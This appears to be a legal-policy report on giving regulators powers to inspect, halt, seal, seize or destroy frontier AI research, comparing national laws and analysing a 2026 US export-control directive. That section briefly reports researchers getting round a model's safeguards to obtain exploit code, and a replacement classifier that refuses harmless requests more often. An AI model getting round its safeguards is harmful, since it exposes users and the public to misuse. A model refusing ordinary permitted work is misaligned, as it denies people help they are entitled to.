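# Legal powers for regulators to monitor, halt and seize high-risk AI research

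## Why a regulator needs a legal power for each step

A legal power, or empowerment, is a rule that allows a public authority to take a stated kind of measure. Empowerments over high-risk AI research let an authority monitor a project, stop it, limit what its developers publish and, as a last resort, seize or destroy computers and models. Aviation and railway regulators have long had empowerments to ground aircraft and hold trains, but few exist specifically for AI. Perez found in *The Law of Stop* (2026) that no AI-specific legal instrument in the United States confers a power to halt a system in operation.

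This report concerns frontier AI, which *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines as highly capable general-purpose models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Anderljung and colleagues doubted that self-regulation would be enough and suggested, among other options, a supervisory authority that could enforce safety standards. But a legislature can create an AI regulator and charge it with protecting the public without giving it the legal power to enter a building.

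### What the state may do, and what it must justify

A private person may do whatever the law does not forbid, but a public authority that wants to interfere with someone's rights must point to a law that allows it. The English judge John Laws stated this rule in a case about Somerset County Council's ban on hunting on its own land. A private landowner could have imposed the same ban for any reason or none, but the Court of Appeal agreed with Laws that the council's ban was unlawful. The Independent's *Regina v Somerset County Council, ex parte Fewings and others* (1995) records that statute required the council to use the land for the benefit, improvement or development of its area, and that most councillors had simply found hunting morally repugnant.

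The older authority is *Entick v. Carrington* (1765), which concerned a seizure. The king's messengers had searched the house of the writer John Entick and taken his papers under a warrant from a secretary of state. They argued that such warrants had been issued for decades and that the power was essential to government. Lord Camden, the judge, rejected both arguments. He said that anyone who even walks on someone else's land must show that "some positive law has empowered or excused him", and for a power this large he expected the law to be "clear in proportion as the power is exorbitant".

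Entick won his case, but the exact wording of the judgment is in some doubt. Lincoln's Inn, a society of London barristers that holds an early manuscript of the case, notes that the familiar printed report did not appear until 1781. Two manuscripts closer to the decision lack its most famous lines, including "If it is law, it will be found in our books."

Continental constitutions state this rule explicitly. Article 5 of the Swiss constitution (1999) makes law the basis and limit of all state activity. The German Basic Law binds the executive directly to the basic rights (Legislationline translation). Poland allows constitutional rights to be limited only by statute. A German statute that restricts a basic right must name the right and the article that contains it. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Article 52* page includes both the Polish provision and the German naming requirement.

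Switzerland also has an exception. Article 36 of its constitution requires a federal act for a significant restriction, except where the danger is serious and immediate and "no other course of action is possible". Building an AI regulator on that exception would be rash, because a government that has seen a risk coming for years, or an official who still has weeks to act, will probably struggle to show that no other course was possible.

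A regulator can still telephone a laboratory to ask how its work is going, publish advice, or sign a testing agreement with a willing company. The legal scholar Bruce Harris calls this freedom a "third source" of governmental authority, alongside statute and the Crown's prerogative. English judges disagree about whether it exists. *Muddled thinking in the Supreme Court on the "third source" of governmental authority* (2013), a post on the blog Public Law for Everyone, defends it but excludes any act that would break existing law or infringe legal rights. Officials who enter private property without consent are trespassing unless a statute authorises them.

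Without a clear legal power, a regulator may have to rely on companies' willingness to comply. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone. Perez notes that the directive is unpublished and its legal basis unstated. OpenAI delayed a release the same month under voluntary agreements alone. Both companies protested, and a firm with less to lose from a quarrel with the government might have refused. An unstated legal basis also leaves a court with little to check.

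For broader evidence, Perez had two language models classify some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 that he kept for analysis, nobody stopped the system. With deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scoring, someone usually had a practical way to intervene but lacked clear authority to use it. With vehicles, robots and autonomous agents, the technical means were mostly missing too, so a statute alone would have achieved little. The figures deserve some caution because they mostly concern products already in use, and because the classification required guesses about interventions that never took place.

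### How a frontier model comes about

An AI developer buys or rents thousands of specialised chips in a data centre and starts a training run, which processes an enormous amount of text and other data over weeks or months. At each step, the software slightly adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, so that the model predicts the data better. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. The developer saves snapshots of the weights, called checkpoints, throughout the run, then tests the model and tunes it further.

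A company may then release the model, either by offering it through a chatbot or a paid connection while keeping the weights to itself, or by publishing the weights for anyone to download. Both are forms of dissemination, which means passing on research results, code, weights or access to a model. The difference matters to a regulator because a company can switch off a chatbot but cannot recall weights that thousands of people have copied.

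The early stages of AI development are governable because training takes so much hardware. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, according to Barnett (2026) in *The Closing Window*, which urges governments to preserve their ability to restrain AI. Once trained, the model runs on a handful of chips. The weights of the largest openly published models fit on a portable drive, at about one terabyte, and ordinary training already spreads many copies across many machines. Barnett therefore rates the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, and calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. He is mainly concerned with whether one state could prove deletion to a rival. A domestic regulator that can question staff and examine logs might accept less certainty, though it too could never rule out a hidden copy.

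A regulator can learn little about AI research from the outside. A large data centre is hard to hide, but its chips look much the same whatever they are computing. Barnett warns that without reporting duties, a dangerous model could be trained and released before officials knew it existed. The developer may not know much more than the regulator, because dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and go undetected, as Anderljung and colleagues argued. Nobody can therefore be sure what a model will be able to do before it exists.

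Intervention works best before training ends, when there is one project in a known place and little or nothing has leaked, but that is also when the evidence of danger is weakest. Any statute therefore has to define what lawyers call a trigger, meaning the facts that must be present before the authority may use a power, and how well it must show them.

### The ladder of measures

The measures open to a regulator range from sending a letter to shredding hard disks. The table below lists them from mildest to most severe, with the rights that each one affects. Article numbers refer to the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union (2016).

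| Measure | What the authority does | Main rights affected |
|---|---|---|
| Request information | Demands answers, documents or test results | Private life and communications (7), personal data (8) |
| Inspect | Enters premises and examines machines and logs | Private life and communications (7), personal data (8), property (17) |
| Impose conditions | Allows work to go on only with, say, tighter security or outside testing | Research (13), business (16), use of property (17) |
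| Halt | Issues a halt order: an order to pause or end a training run, a research project or the running of a model | Research (13), occupation (15), business (16) |
| Restrict release | Forbids, delays or limits dissemination | Expression (11), research (13), intellectual property (17) |
| Seize | Takes an object into official custody, in principle for a time | Property (17); also 7 and 8 if the object holds private records |
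| Seal | Officially closes a room, machine or record so that opening it is detectable and punishable | Property (17), occupation (15), business (16) |
| Confiscate | Permanently deprives the owner of an object | Property (17) |
| Destroy | Erases weights or data, or wrecks equipment, beyond recovery | Property, including intellectual property (17), research (13) |

The order is only rough, since sealing one cabinet for two days disrupts a laboratory far less than a year-long halt. Sealing ranks above seizure here because closing a room stops all the work inside it, including that of people unconnected with the danger. Seizure can be severe even when the owner gets the object back. In *Wilkes v Wood* (1763), as reported on BAILII, counsel for the politician John Wilkes, whose papers government messengers had taken, argued that this was the hardest kind of wrong to repair. The same worry applies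 to a company's unpublished research, because officials who return the disks still know what they read on them.

These rights are not absolute. The Charter's guarantee that scientific research shall be "free of constraint" does not bar every halt order. The official explanation on the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Article 13* page derives this freedom from the freedoms of thought and expression, and permits the same limitations on it as the European Convention on Human Rights permits on expression. The text is stricter on confiscation. The state may deprive people of their possessions only in the public interest, under conditions set by law, and with fair compensation paid in good time.

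Article 52 of the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights applies to every step. Any limit on a Charter right must be provided for by law, preserve the essence of the right, and be proportionate. A measure is proportionate if it is suitable for its aim, is the mildest measure that works, and imposes no greater burden than its aim justifies. Graduated powers are useful because a regulator with only the most severe ones cannot choose the mildest measure that works, and may overreact or do nothing.

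The Charter binds EU member states only when they implement Union law. A purely national AI statute would have to comply with the national constitution and the Convention, but the legal limits would often be similar, since the Charter's rights to private life, expression and property have the same meaning and scope as their Convention counterparts.

Lord Camden thought that a legal power to take one step does not carry with it the power to take others. In *Entick v. Carrington*, counsel had argued that if a privy counsellor could imprison people for high treason, he could also do so for lesser offences. Camden answered that the opposite rule applies to special authorities, which are "always strictly confined to the letter". By that reasoning, a regulator with an express power to seize computers could not assume that it may also order their owner to pause a training run, even if the owner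 would much prefer a pause to losing the computers.

Modern English law is a little looser. In a 2013 case about colleges that sponsor student visas, Lord Sumption held that a statutory power brings with it incidental administrative powers that the statute does not spell out. But he held that measures that are coercive or infringe legal rights need specific statutory authority. Public Law for Everyone calls this reasoning muddled, because if the incidental power comes from the statute, whether it includes coercion should depend on what the statute means, and no general rule can settle that in advance. The criticism seems logically right, but it does little to help a regulator, who would learn what the statute means only after a court had ruled on a measure already taken.

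A single section of a statute can give a regulator the legal power for several steps. Some statutes use a general clause, which allows whatever measures are necessary against a danger without listing them. Others give explicit powers, each of which names a measure, such as sealing, and sets its own conditions. How severe a measure a general clause can authorise depends on the precision requirement, the constitutional rule that a law must be clear enough for people to foresee, and courts to check, what an authority may do.

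### An invented laboratory

Northlab, an invented laboratory, rents 4,000 AI chips in a data hall that it shares with a hospital's computer systems. It is on day 39 of a 60-day training run. It plans to publish the model's weights when the run ends, and it keeps a copy of them abroad. An employee has reported to the regulator that the model shows dangerous capabilities.

As far as anyone yet knows, Northlab has done nothing illegal. The regulator has no test results of its own, only a report that may be accurate, mistaken or malicious. Halting the run today would leave about two million chip-hours of planned computing unused, but someone could resume training elsewhere from the checkpoints saved in the first 39 days. The chips belong to another company, which may know nothing about the model. Cutting the power to the hall or sealing its doors could shut down the hospital's systems. The copy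 abroad is outside the territory where the regulator's officers can act. The day of publication matters most, because after it an order against Northlab will no longer reach everyone who can run the model.

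## Checking which powers already exist

Before asking a legislature for new powers, a drafter needs to know which existing ones would reach a project like Northlab's. For each step on the ladder of measures, that means finding out which office may order it, against whom, on what facts, and what happens to someone who refuses. The exact wording matters because a statute can make an official responsible for a danger without giving that official the power to end it. Perez cites American workplace safety law, under which an inspector who finds an imminent danger may only inform the employer and employees and recommend that the Secretary of Labor go to court.

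The drafter also needs to check whether anyone could carry out a regulator's order. If nobody has built a way to switch a system off, a power to order a shutdown achieves nothing until another provision requires the developer to build one.

### How often the missing piece is a legal power

Perez's incident study is the best attempt so far to measure which of the two is usually missing. He took 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex each classified the incidents, without seeing the other's answers, by whether AI was central to the harm, what (if anything) had stopped the system, and whether someone could have stopped it. Perez settled disagreements using rules he had fixed beforehand and his own review. He dropped 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental, leaving 1,213.

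Nobody stopped the system in 972 of these. Of the 241 stops, 76 were by companies withdrawing their own systems, 58 by government agencies, 41 by courts, and 34 by platforms or cloud providers. The other 32 were automatic cutoffs inside the system, the nearest thing to a kill switch.

Perez then classified the 972 incidents by what had gone wrong. In 340, someone had a way to stop the system and did not use it. In the other 632, no one had a way to stop it, because legal authority was missing in 506 cases and technology in 126. He classed no incident as impossible to stop even in principle.

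The four-to-one ratio depends heavily on one coding rule. Perez instructed the models to count deepfakes and other AI-generated content spread through platforms as legal gaps, reasoning that the main thing missing was a duty to remove the material. That rule appears in Claude's explanations for 331 of the 506 legal gaps. Without those, the lead shrinks to 175 legal gaps against 126 technical ones. In his own check, Perez reverses only the 78 cases that the rule settled after the two models had disagreed, which lowers the legal share from 80 per cent to between 68 and 77.

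The coding was also unreliable on the most important questions. The models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80 per cent of incidents, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60 per cent. Perez audited 24 incidents on which they had agreed and corrected five. He had picked hard cases, so that error rate does not apply to the whole set, but it shows that two models from rival companies can make the same mistake. He has no agreement figure for the split between legal and technical gaps.

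The overall ratio is probably the wrong one to use for frontier AI. Among autonomous systems, 30 of the 35 gaps were technical, as were 51 of the 64 among physical harms. These numbers are small and come from a breakdown that Perez had not planned in advance, but the difference is large. They suggest that a statute on autonomous systems should pair the power to order a stop with a duty to keep a means of stopping the system available. The developer can normally end a training run itself, so in that case the legal power is more likely to be missing.

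### What the AI statutes provide

Perez also read forty instruments written specifically for AI, from statutes and treaties to technical standards and company policies. He counted a stop requirement as binding if it let an authority order a halt, required a private party to carry out a halt, or required developers to build in the ability to halt. Seven met this definition: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Korean framework acts, two sets of Chinese measures and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence.

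Even seven is a generous count. The Californian provision concerns labelling. It requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of discovering that the customer has altered the system so that it can no longer mark its output as AI-generated. The EU can order a general-purpose model off the market, but the AI Act leaves private companies in control of the "stop" button on a running system. Under Perez's classification, none of the seven targets model development. Promises to halt development appear only in voluntary documents. OpenAI, for example, has committed to stop further work on a model that reaches its highest risk threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards.

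Countries without a frontier developer have mostly chosen soft law too. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found only 22 per cent of the relevant provisions in binding law. Four in five of the responsible bodies had mandates that predate general-purpose AI, and almost none of the bodies that evaluate models had the power to act on what they found. A drafter in one of these countries may therefore find a capable testing institute but have to look in telecommunications or data protection law for powers to act on its findings.

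Korea, Vietnam and China have gone furthest in empowering public authorities to halt AI activities. The table shows which authorities can issue which orders, and under what conditions.

| Provision | Who may act | What they may order | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, art. 60(3) | Head of any central administrative agency | Request that developers, users or providers activate an emergency shutdown; they must comply unless they have good cause not to | Need to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies |
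| Korea, Framework Act on AI, art. 40(3) | Minister of Science and ICT | Order an AI business to cease or correct a violation | An investigation has established a breach of the Act |
| Vietnam, Law on AI, art. 12 | Competent state agencies | Require temporary suspension, recall or reassessment of a system | A serious incident, and necessity |
| Vietnam, Law on AI, art. 35 | State authority in charge of AI | Request suspension or termination of a system that was running before the law took effect | The authority's own finding of a risk of serious harm |
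| China, generative AI measures (2023), art. 21 | The relevant regulatory departments | Order suspension of the service | A violation, plus refusal to correct it or serious circumstances |
| China, human-like AI measures (2026), art. 30 | Cyberspace, industry and public security departments | Require suspension of user registration or other services; in the last resort, order the provider to stop the service | A violation; for the final order, refusal to correct it or serious circumstances |

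Article 60 of the older Korean act, from 2020, comes closest to a true emergency power because it requires neither a breach nor an accident. But under paragraphs 1 and 2, the Minister may only describe and recommend an emergency shutdown function, not make anyone install it, so an agency might demand a shutdown that the company cannot carry out. The newer Korean act funds research into how such a function might work. Any agency head may request a shutdown, so no particular agency has to prepare to do so.

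Perez considers Vietnam's allocation of responsibilities the most complete of any national instrument he surveyed. Article 12 requires developers and providers to repair, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and the agency can intervene without waiting to see whether they do. It cannot use this power before an incident occurs. Article 35 lets the authority act on risk alone, which suits prevention far better, but it is a transitional rule. It covers systems already in operation on 1 March 2026, whose owners have 12 months to comply with the law, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance. Vietnam's preventive power will therefore lapse by September 2027 unless the legislature extends it.

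The Chinese measures require the provider to act first. Article 14 of the 2023 measures requires providers to stop generating and transmitting illegal content once they discover it, and article 24 of the 2026 measures requires them to limit or stop a service that poses a major security threat. Article 24 also requires them to store the relevant records, and is one of very few provisions anywhere on preserving evidence during a halt. Regulators normally suspend a service only after warnings and an order to correct, but they can skip these steps in serious circumstances. The 2026 measures cap fines at 200,000 yuan, so an order to stop is a more serious sanction than a fine for a large developer.

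None of these powers would clearly let a regulator halt Northlab's training run. Northlab has had no incident, has broken no rule that anyone knows of, and offers no service to suspend. Only Korea's article 60(3) covers developers without requiring a breach or an incident. To use it, the agency would have to argue from one employee's report that harm to life was imminent, with three weeks of training left.

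### American powers that could stretch to AI

Perez left out laws, such as vehicle codes, that regulate older activities in which AI is now used. In the United States, a drafter must look to these general laws because the AI-specific ones provide so little authority. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memorandum, examines whether they could support a full system for tracking and licensing frontier models and the chips they depend on. It concludes that they could not, even though it deliberately includes improbable candidates such as the Atomic Energy Act. Each of the four most relevant powers could support only part of such a system.

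The Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, lets the President direct private industry for national defence. Section 705 lets him demand information, and the Biden administration used it to make developers report on training, security and safety tests. Title I lets him prioritise some contracts and allocate materials, services and facilities. As LawAI explains, a government could in theory reserve chips for companies that meet its licensing conditions, or order a company to put other work ahead of a dangerous model. No administration has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War. Critics of the reporting rule objected that the Act covers production, not restriction. LawAI finds that objection dubious, but it would be stronger against an order meant solely to stop a training run. The 2019 re-enactment ran only to September 2025, so a drafter would first have to check whether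 and how Congress renewed the Act.

Export controls are faster and more flexible. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires licences to export many goods, programs and technologies with both civilian and military uses. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. BIS can also send a company a private "is informed" letter telling it that a particular transaction now needs a licence. But export controls do not stop an American company from training a model in the United States with American staff. They also generally do not apply to software that anyone may obtain and pass on freely, so they largely do not cover openly published weights.

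The International Emergency Economic Powers Act allows the President, in a declared emergency, to block dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest. The Treasury already uses it to bar certain cloud services to Russia. The Act gives little power over a purely domestic laboratory, and an amendment protects "informational materials" from control. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a model and its outputs arguably fall within that protection.

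Consumer protection law can be used to make a company delete a model. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Everalbum, a photo app company, to delete the models it had developed from face data collected without proper consent. The FTC could act because Everalbum had mistreated its users. Its authority covers unfair and deceptive practices, so it would have no case against a company that had trained a dangerous model honestly. The FTC also had to accept Everalbum's sworn statement that it had deleted the models.

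Executive Order 14,409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, adds no power to this list. It directs officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers could show the government a frontier model up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and it states that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. It also tells the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but this helps only after a break-in. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown, but Congress has not enacted it.

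### The June 2026 directive

Ten days after that order, the Commerce Department used one of the existing powers more broadly than anyone had before. On 9 June Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners. The two share one underlying model, but Fable 5 has safeguards that block dangerous requests, including many about hacking. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers got round these safeguards and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

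After the government learned of Amazon's report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter on the afternoon of 12 June. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. According to News Times (2026), Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

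The letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, cites two provisions as the directive's legal basis, though Perez treats that basis as unstated. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes both. One, in the Export Control Reform Act, authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, in the export regulations, lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will be put to military-intelligence use in countries such as China and Russia.

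Anthropic withdrew access for everyone because this limit on foreigners took effect at once, which left no time to build a nationality check. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the limit also covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Business customers made checking nationality even harder. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that many companies build such models into their own tools, and that an American firm's account may pass on requests from foreign staff.

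Lawyers disagreed about whether Commerce had the power. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the legal authority plausible and the facts murky. The main difficulty is that people who use Fable 5 receive its answers, not its weights or code. Mayer Brown notes that BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, and that companies had relied on this advice since. Congress was also considering a bill to bring remote access under export control. The bill is weaker evidence that Commerce lacked the power, because legislatures sometimes spell out a power that an agency already has.

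Commerce's best reply is probably to cite distillation, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If enough answers can reproduce the technology, giving access to the model begins to resemble handing over the technology. Harvard Law Review doubts that this argument would succeed. With much labor, engineers can also reconstruct source code from the finished program a computer runs, yet the regulations do not treat showing that program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

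The second ground also fitted badly, because it concerns military intelligence in a defined set of countries, while the letter covered every foreign national, including Canadians and Britons. One of Anthropic's customers, a firm with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its statutory authority.

Access came back in stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations, and Anthropic's foreign employees, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Fable 5 stayed offline while Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says it blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also refuses harmless requests more often. Researchers at Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable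 5 returned the next day, before any court had decided whether the letter was lawful.

Anthropic complied throughout but thought the order was unjustified. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it had seen only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new frontier releases. It later reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried could reproduce the one demonstrated attack. Anthropic had an interest in the results of these tests, but other companies could easily repeat them. It still wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

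The government gave its fullest defence in July, when BIS Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler testified before a House committee. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that the letter was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model, and that such letters, unlike licence applications, do not need sign-off from other departments. His testimony answered only part of what members of Congress had asked. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), a letter from two Democrats and two Republicans, had asked whether Commerce followed the separate consultation and public notice procedure that the Export Control Reform Act sets out for emerging technologies, what would end the restriction, and who would decide that.

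### What a borrowed power leaves out

The power officials used was not written for AI, but it worked quickly. Both models were offline within hours, and Anthropic repaired the weakness in under three weeks. Even if officials sincerely believed the danger was urgent, they had no AI-specific power to use instead.

But the power did not match the danger, because export law concerns foreigners, while anyone who knew the technique could get round Fable 5's safeguards, whatever their nationality. Anthropic withdrew the model completely only because it could not verify its users' nationality. Had it been able to, it could have complied fully with the letter and left millions of Americans using a model with the same weakness. Any company that checks its customers' nationality could do the same.

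The mismatch also distorted the argument. Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the bypass was. That would have been the legal question under a safety statute, but a court reviewing this letter would have had to spend much of its time on the meaning of "export". The provisions also did not set out how the restriction would end. It applied "until further notice", and ended with a repair whose terms the company and the department worked out between themselves. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick as writing afterwards that they had worked together "to analyze and approve Fable 5", although the President had disclaimed mandatory preclearance only four weeks earlier.

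Kessler saw an advantage in this. He told Congress that BIS could restrict the spread of a model whose developer stayed out of the voluntary framework, and that the industry now knew this, S&P Global reports. The threat may well make companies cooperate, but it also makes an officially voluntary framework depend on an untested reading of export law. A single court ruling against that reading could remove the threat.

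If Northlab were American, export control would fit its case better than it fit Fable 5, because handing over weights, unlike answering questions, is probably a release of technology. BIS might require a licence before Northlab sent new checkpoints to its copy abroad or let foreign staff handle the weights. But American staff could keep training until day 60, and the weights would generally fall outside the regulations once Northlab had published them. The first gap on the drafter's list is therefore the lack of a power to halt the training run.

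## Choosing between general and explicit powers

A legislature could close the gap that Northlab exposes with a one-sentence general clause allowing the regulator to "take any measure necessary to avert a serious danger from AI research". This would cover halting the run, searching the offices and locking the data hall, as well as measures nobody has thought of yet. Alternatively, the legislature could write a chapter of explicit powers. The choice affects how quickly officials will act and whether a court will uphold their actions.

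### What each kind of power is good for

General clauses suit dangers that nobody can describe in advance. If a model's developer cannot say what it will be able to do, a legislature is unlikely to foresee every power a regulator might need. AI also changes faster than parliaments legislate, so a list of powers that is complete when enacted may soon have gaps.

An incomplete list of powers can be worse than no list, because judges may treat an omission as deliberate. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) concerned the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lists the President's emergency powers in nine verbs, from "investigate" to "prohibit". President Trump used the Act to impose tariffs on goods from every trading partner. Six of the nine justices held that he could not. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that Congress would have named tariffs if it had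 meant to include them, as it had in other statutes. The government relied on the verb "regulate", but Roberts replied that if this word were as broad as the main dissent suggested, the other eight verbs would be "wasted ink". If a drafter lists inspection, seizure and sealing but forgets halt orders, courts may therefore rule that the regulator cannot halt anything, even if the list includes a word as broad as "control".

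Explicit powers let a company know what officials may do and prepare for it, for instance by keeping a risky project on separate machines so that a seal would not stop its other work. They also let judges check whether the regulator met each condition for sealing a room. Under a general clause, judges have to decide whether the measure was necessary, and they may accept the regulator's word on such a technical question.

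Supporters of explicit powers also expect officials to act more readily when a statute names the measure, because an inspector who must decide immediately whether to lock a company's computing facility will worry about a lawsuit. That is plausible, but officials with a minister's backing may act boldly even under a vague power. In June 2026, for example, the Commerce Department forced Fable 5 offline within hours on a disputed reading of export law. The argument is stronger for an independent regulator that would face the lawsuit alone.

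Regulated industries sometimes want more detailed rules. *Splicing genes, splitting society* (Gill 1995) describes how German scientists and companies accused state authorities, especially in Hesse, of imposing arbitrary safety measures to obstruct genetic engineering. Some supporters of the technology responded by demanding tighter, more detailed rules that would leave officials less discretion. But detailed rules also constrained the scientists. After bad weather, those at one field test announced their sowing only one day ahead instead of the required three, and somebody reported them to the authorities.

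Much of the disagreement over general and explicit powers disappears if a statute describes the danger broadly but lists the measures officials may take. A broad description of the danger makes sense because nobody can list everything future models might do. The measures can be listed because there are far fewer ways to stop a computing project, and they change more slowly. The statute can explicitly authorise officials to order people to stop, cut the power or the network, close the room, or seize the machines.

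### How precise European law must be

The European Convention on Human Rights allows states to limit free expression only by measures "prescribed by law". The European Court of Human Rights gave the leading interpretation of that phrase in *The Sunday Times case* (1979). English courts had forbidden the newspaper to publish an article about thalidomide, a drug that had caused severe birth defects, while lawsuits against the company that sold it were pending. The case note *Offence must be 'in accordance with law'* quotes the Court's test, which requires the law to be adequately accessible and precise enough for people to foresee, "if need be with appropriate advice", the consequences their actions may have. The Court required only a reasonable degree of foreseeability, because experience shows that absolute certainty is unattainable.

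The English rules on contempt of court passed this test even though judges had developed them case by case. The newspaper still won, because the ban on publication was not necessary in a democratic society, according to inimoigustegiid.ee's Estonian summary, *Sunday Times vs. Ühendkuningriik (Nr. 1)*. In *Silver and Others v. the United Kingdom*, a case about prisoners' letters, the European Court of Human Rights applied the same principles to the right to private life, home and correspondence. These principles therefore govern inspections and the seizure of records as well as bans on publication.

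The reference to advice helps an AI regulator because frontier developers employ lawyers who can work out what a technical statute means for them. Such a statute can therefore be harder to follow than a law addressed to pedestrians.

*Gillan and Quinton v. the United Kingdom* concerned the power to stop and search pedestrians under section 44 of the Terrorism Act 2000. A senior police officer could authorise stop and search throughout an area if he considered it "expedient" for preventing terrorism, and any constable in uniform could then search people there without reasonable suspicion. In January 2010 the European Court of Human Rights held that the powers were "neither sufficiently circumscribed nor subject to adequate legal safeguards against abuse". The Court observed that "expedient" means no more than helpful, so the senior officer never had to consider whether the searches were necessary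 or proportionate. It also criticised the breadth of the individual constable's discretion.

Section 44 was an explicit power that named the measure and the officers who could use it, but it failed because it put almost no limit on when they could do so. A drafter therefore gains little by adding the word "sealing" to a statute without also stating what facts justify a seal and how long it may last.

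Conversely, a vaguely worded power can survive a legal challenge if it is subject to strong limits. The former European Commission of Human Rights accepted that the British Security Service could act in the undefined "interests of national security", because the statute expressly limited the Service's functions and a tribunal and a commissioner supervised it. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court upheld another power to search without suspicion, which the police could authorise only for a short period and only where they reasonably believed that serious violence might occur.

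German law also requires parliament to make the crucial decisions itself wherever the state regulates basic rights, according to the German Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), a judgment about a nuclear reactor. How much parliament must settle depends on the subject and on how strongly the measure affects people.

The police acts of the German states combine general and explicit powers. They contain a general clause and a list of "standard measures", such as searching a home or taking an object into custody, each with its own conditions. The police may not use the general clause to avoid those conditions. If the act requires a judge's order for a home search, officers cannot search without one by calling the search a necessary measure. The general clause mainly covers milder or unforeseen measures that are not on the list.

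An AI regulator could copy this structure, but the traditional German idea of danger may be too narrow for it. In police law, a danger is a situation that will probably lead to harm if nobody intervenes. Gill explains that officials have broad authority to avert an immediate hazard and a separate authority to impose safety measures against future harm. One employee's report about Northlab might not show that harm is probable. A statute covering such cases would have to explicitly authorize precautionary action and define what evidence is enough to justify it.

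Switzerland's constitution requires a stronger legal basis for more serious restrictions of basic rights. Under Article 36, a government ordinance can support a minor restriction, but a significant one needs a federal act. The article's emergency exception works as a general clause of last resort, and drafters can use its conditions as a tested description of the emergencies in which a constitution allows a measure that no statute names.

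### A reactor and an insulin plant

In December 1972 German authorities granted the first partial permit for a reactor at Kalkar. It was a fast breeder, a type that can produce more nuclear fuel than it consumes. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued. The Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the operator took "every necessary precaution in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". A higher administrative court doubted that parliament could leave so much open for a technology with such serious implications, and referred the question to the German Constitutional Court.

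The judges upheld the Act. They agreed that only parliament could decide whether to permit nuclear energy, because that decision affects everyone's freedom and living conditions, but they found that parliament had made that decision and could leave the safety standard open. They compared three ways to write such a standard. If a statute refers to generally recognised technical rules, officials need only find out what most practitioners think, but the standard lags behind new technology. If it refers to the state of the art, the standard lags less, but the facts are harder to establish. The Atomic Energy Act refers to existing scientific knowledge, which keeps the law most up to date but leaves officials and courts with the hardest questions.

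The judges thought rigid rules would have made people less safe. They called the open wording a "dynamic protection of fundamental rights", since the executive can adjust safety measures as knowledge grows and is better equipped to do so than parliament. The wording still required that the more serious the possible consequences, the lower the probability of an accident had to be. *Constitution and Laws*, a page from the German environment ministry (BMUV), summarises the resulting benchmark: an authority may grant a licence only if it can practically rule out the hazard, judged by the state of science and technology.

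Kalkar is the best European precedent for defining AI danger in open terms, but it gives much weaker support for leaving the choice of measures open, because the Court was judging a licensing rule. Refusing a licence prevents a plant from opening, while sealing a laboratory stops people who are already at work, and the Court held that the precision required of a law depends on the intensity of the regulation. The farmer was complaining that the state had done too little, so the Court never had to consider how an operator might foresee a shutdown order.

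The formula also assumes that scientific knowledge gives a usable answer. Germany's genetic engineering law used a similar phrase, "state of the art in science and technology", and Gill found that its meaning depended on whether one emphasised that nothing had gone wrong so far or how little anyone understood about how modified organisms interact with their environment. People argue about frontier AI in much the same way. An AI statute with this wording would leave the regulator to take a side in each case and defend it before a judge.

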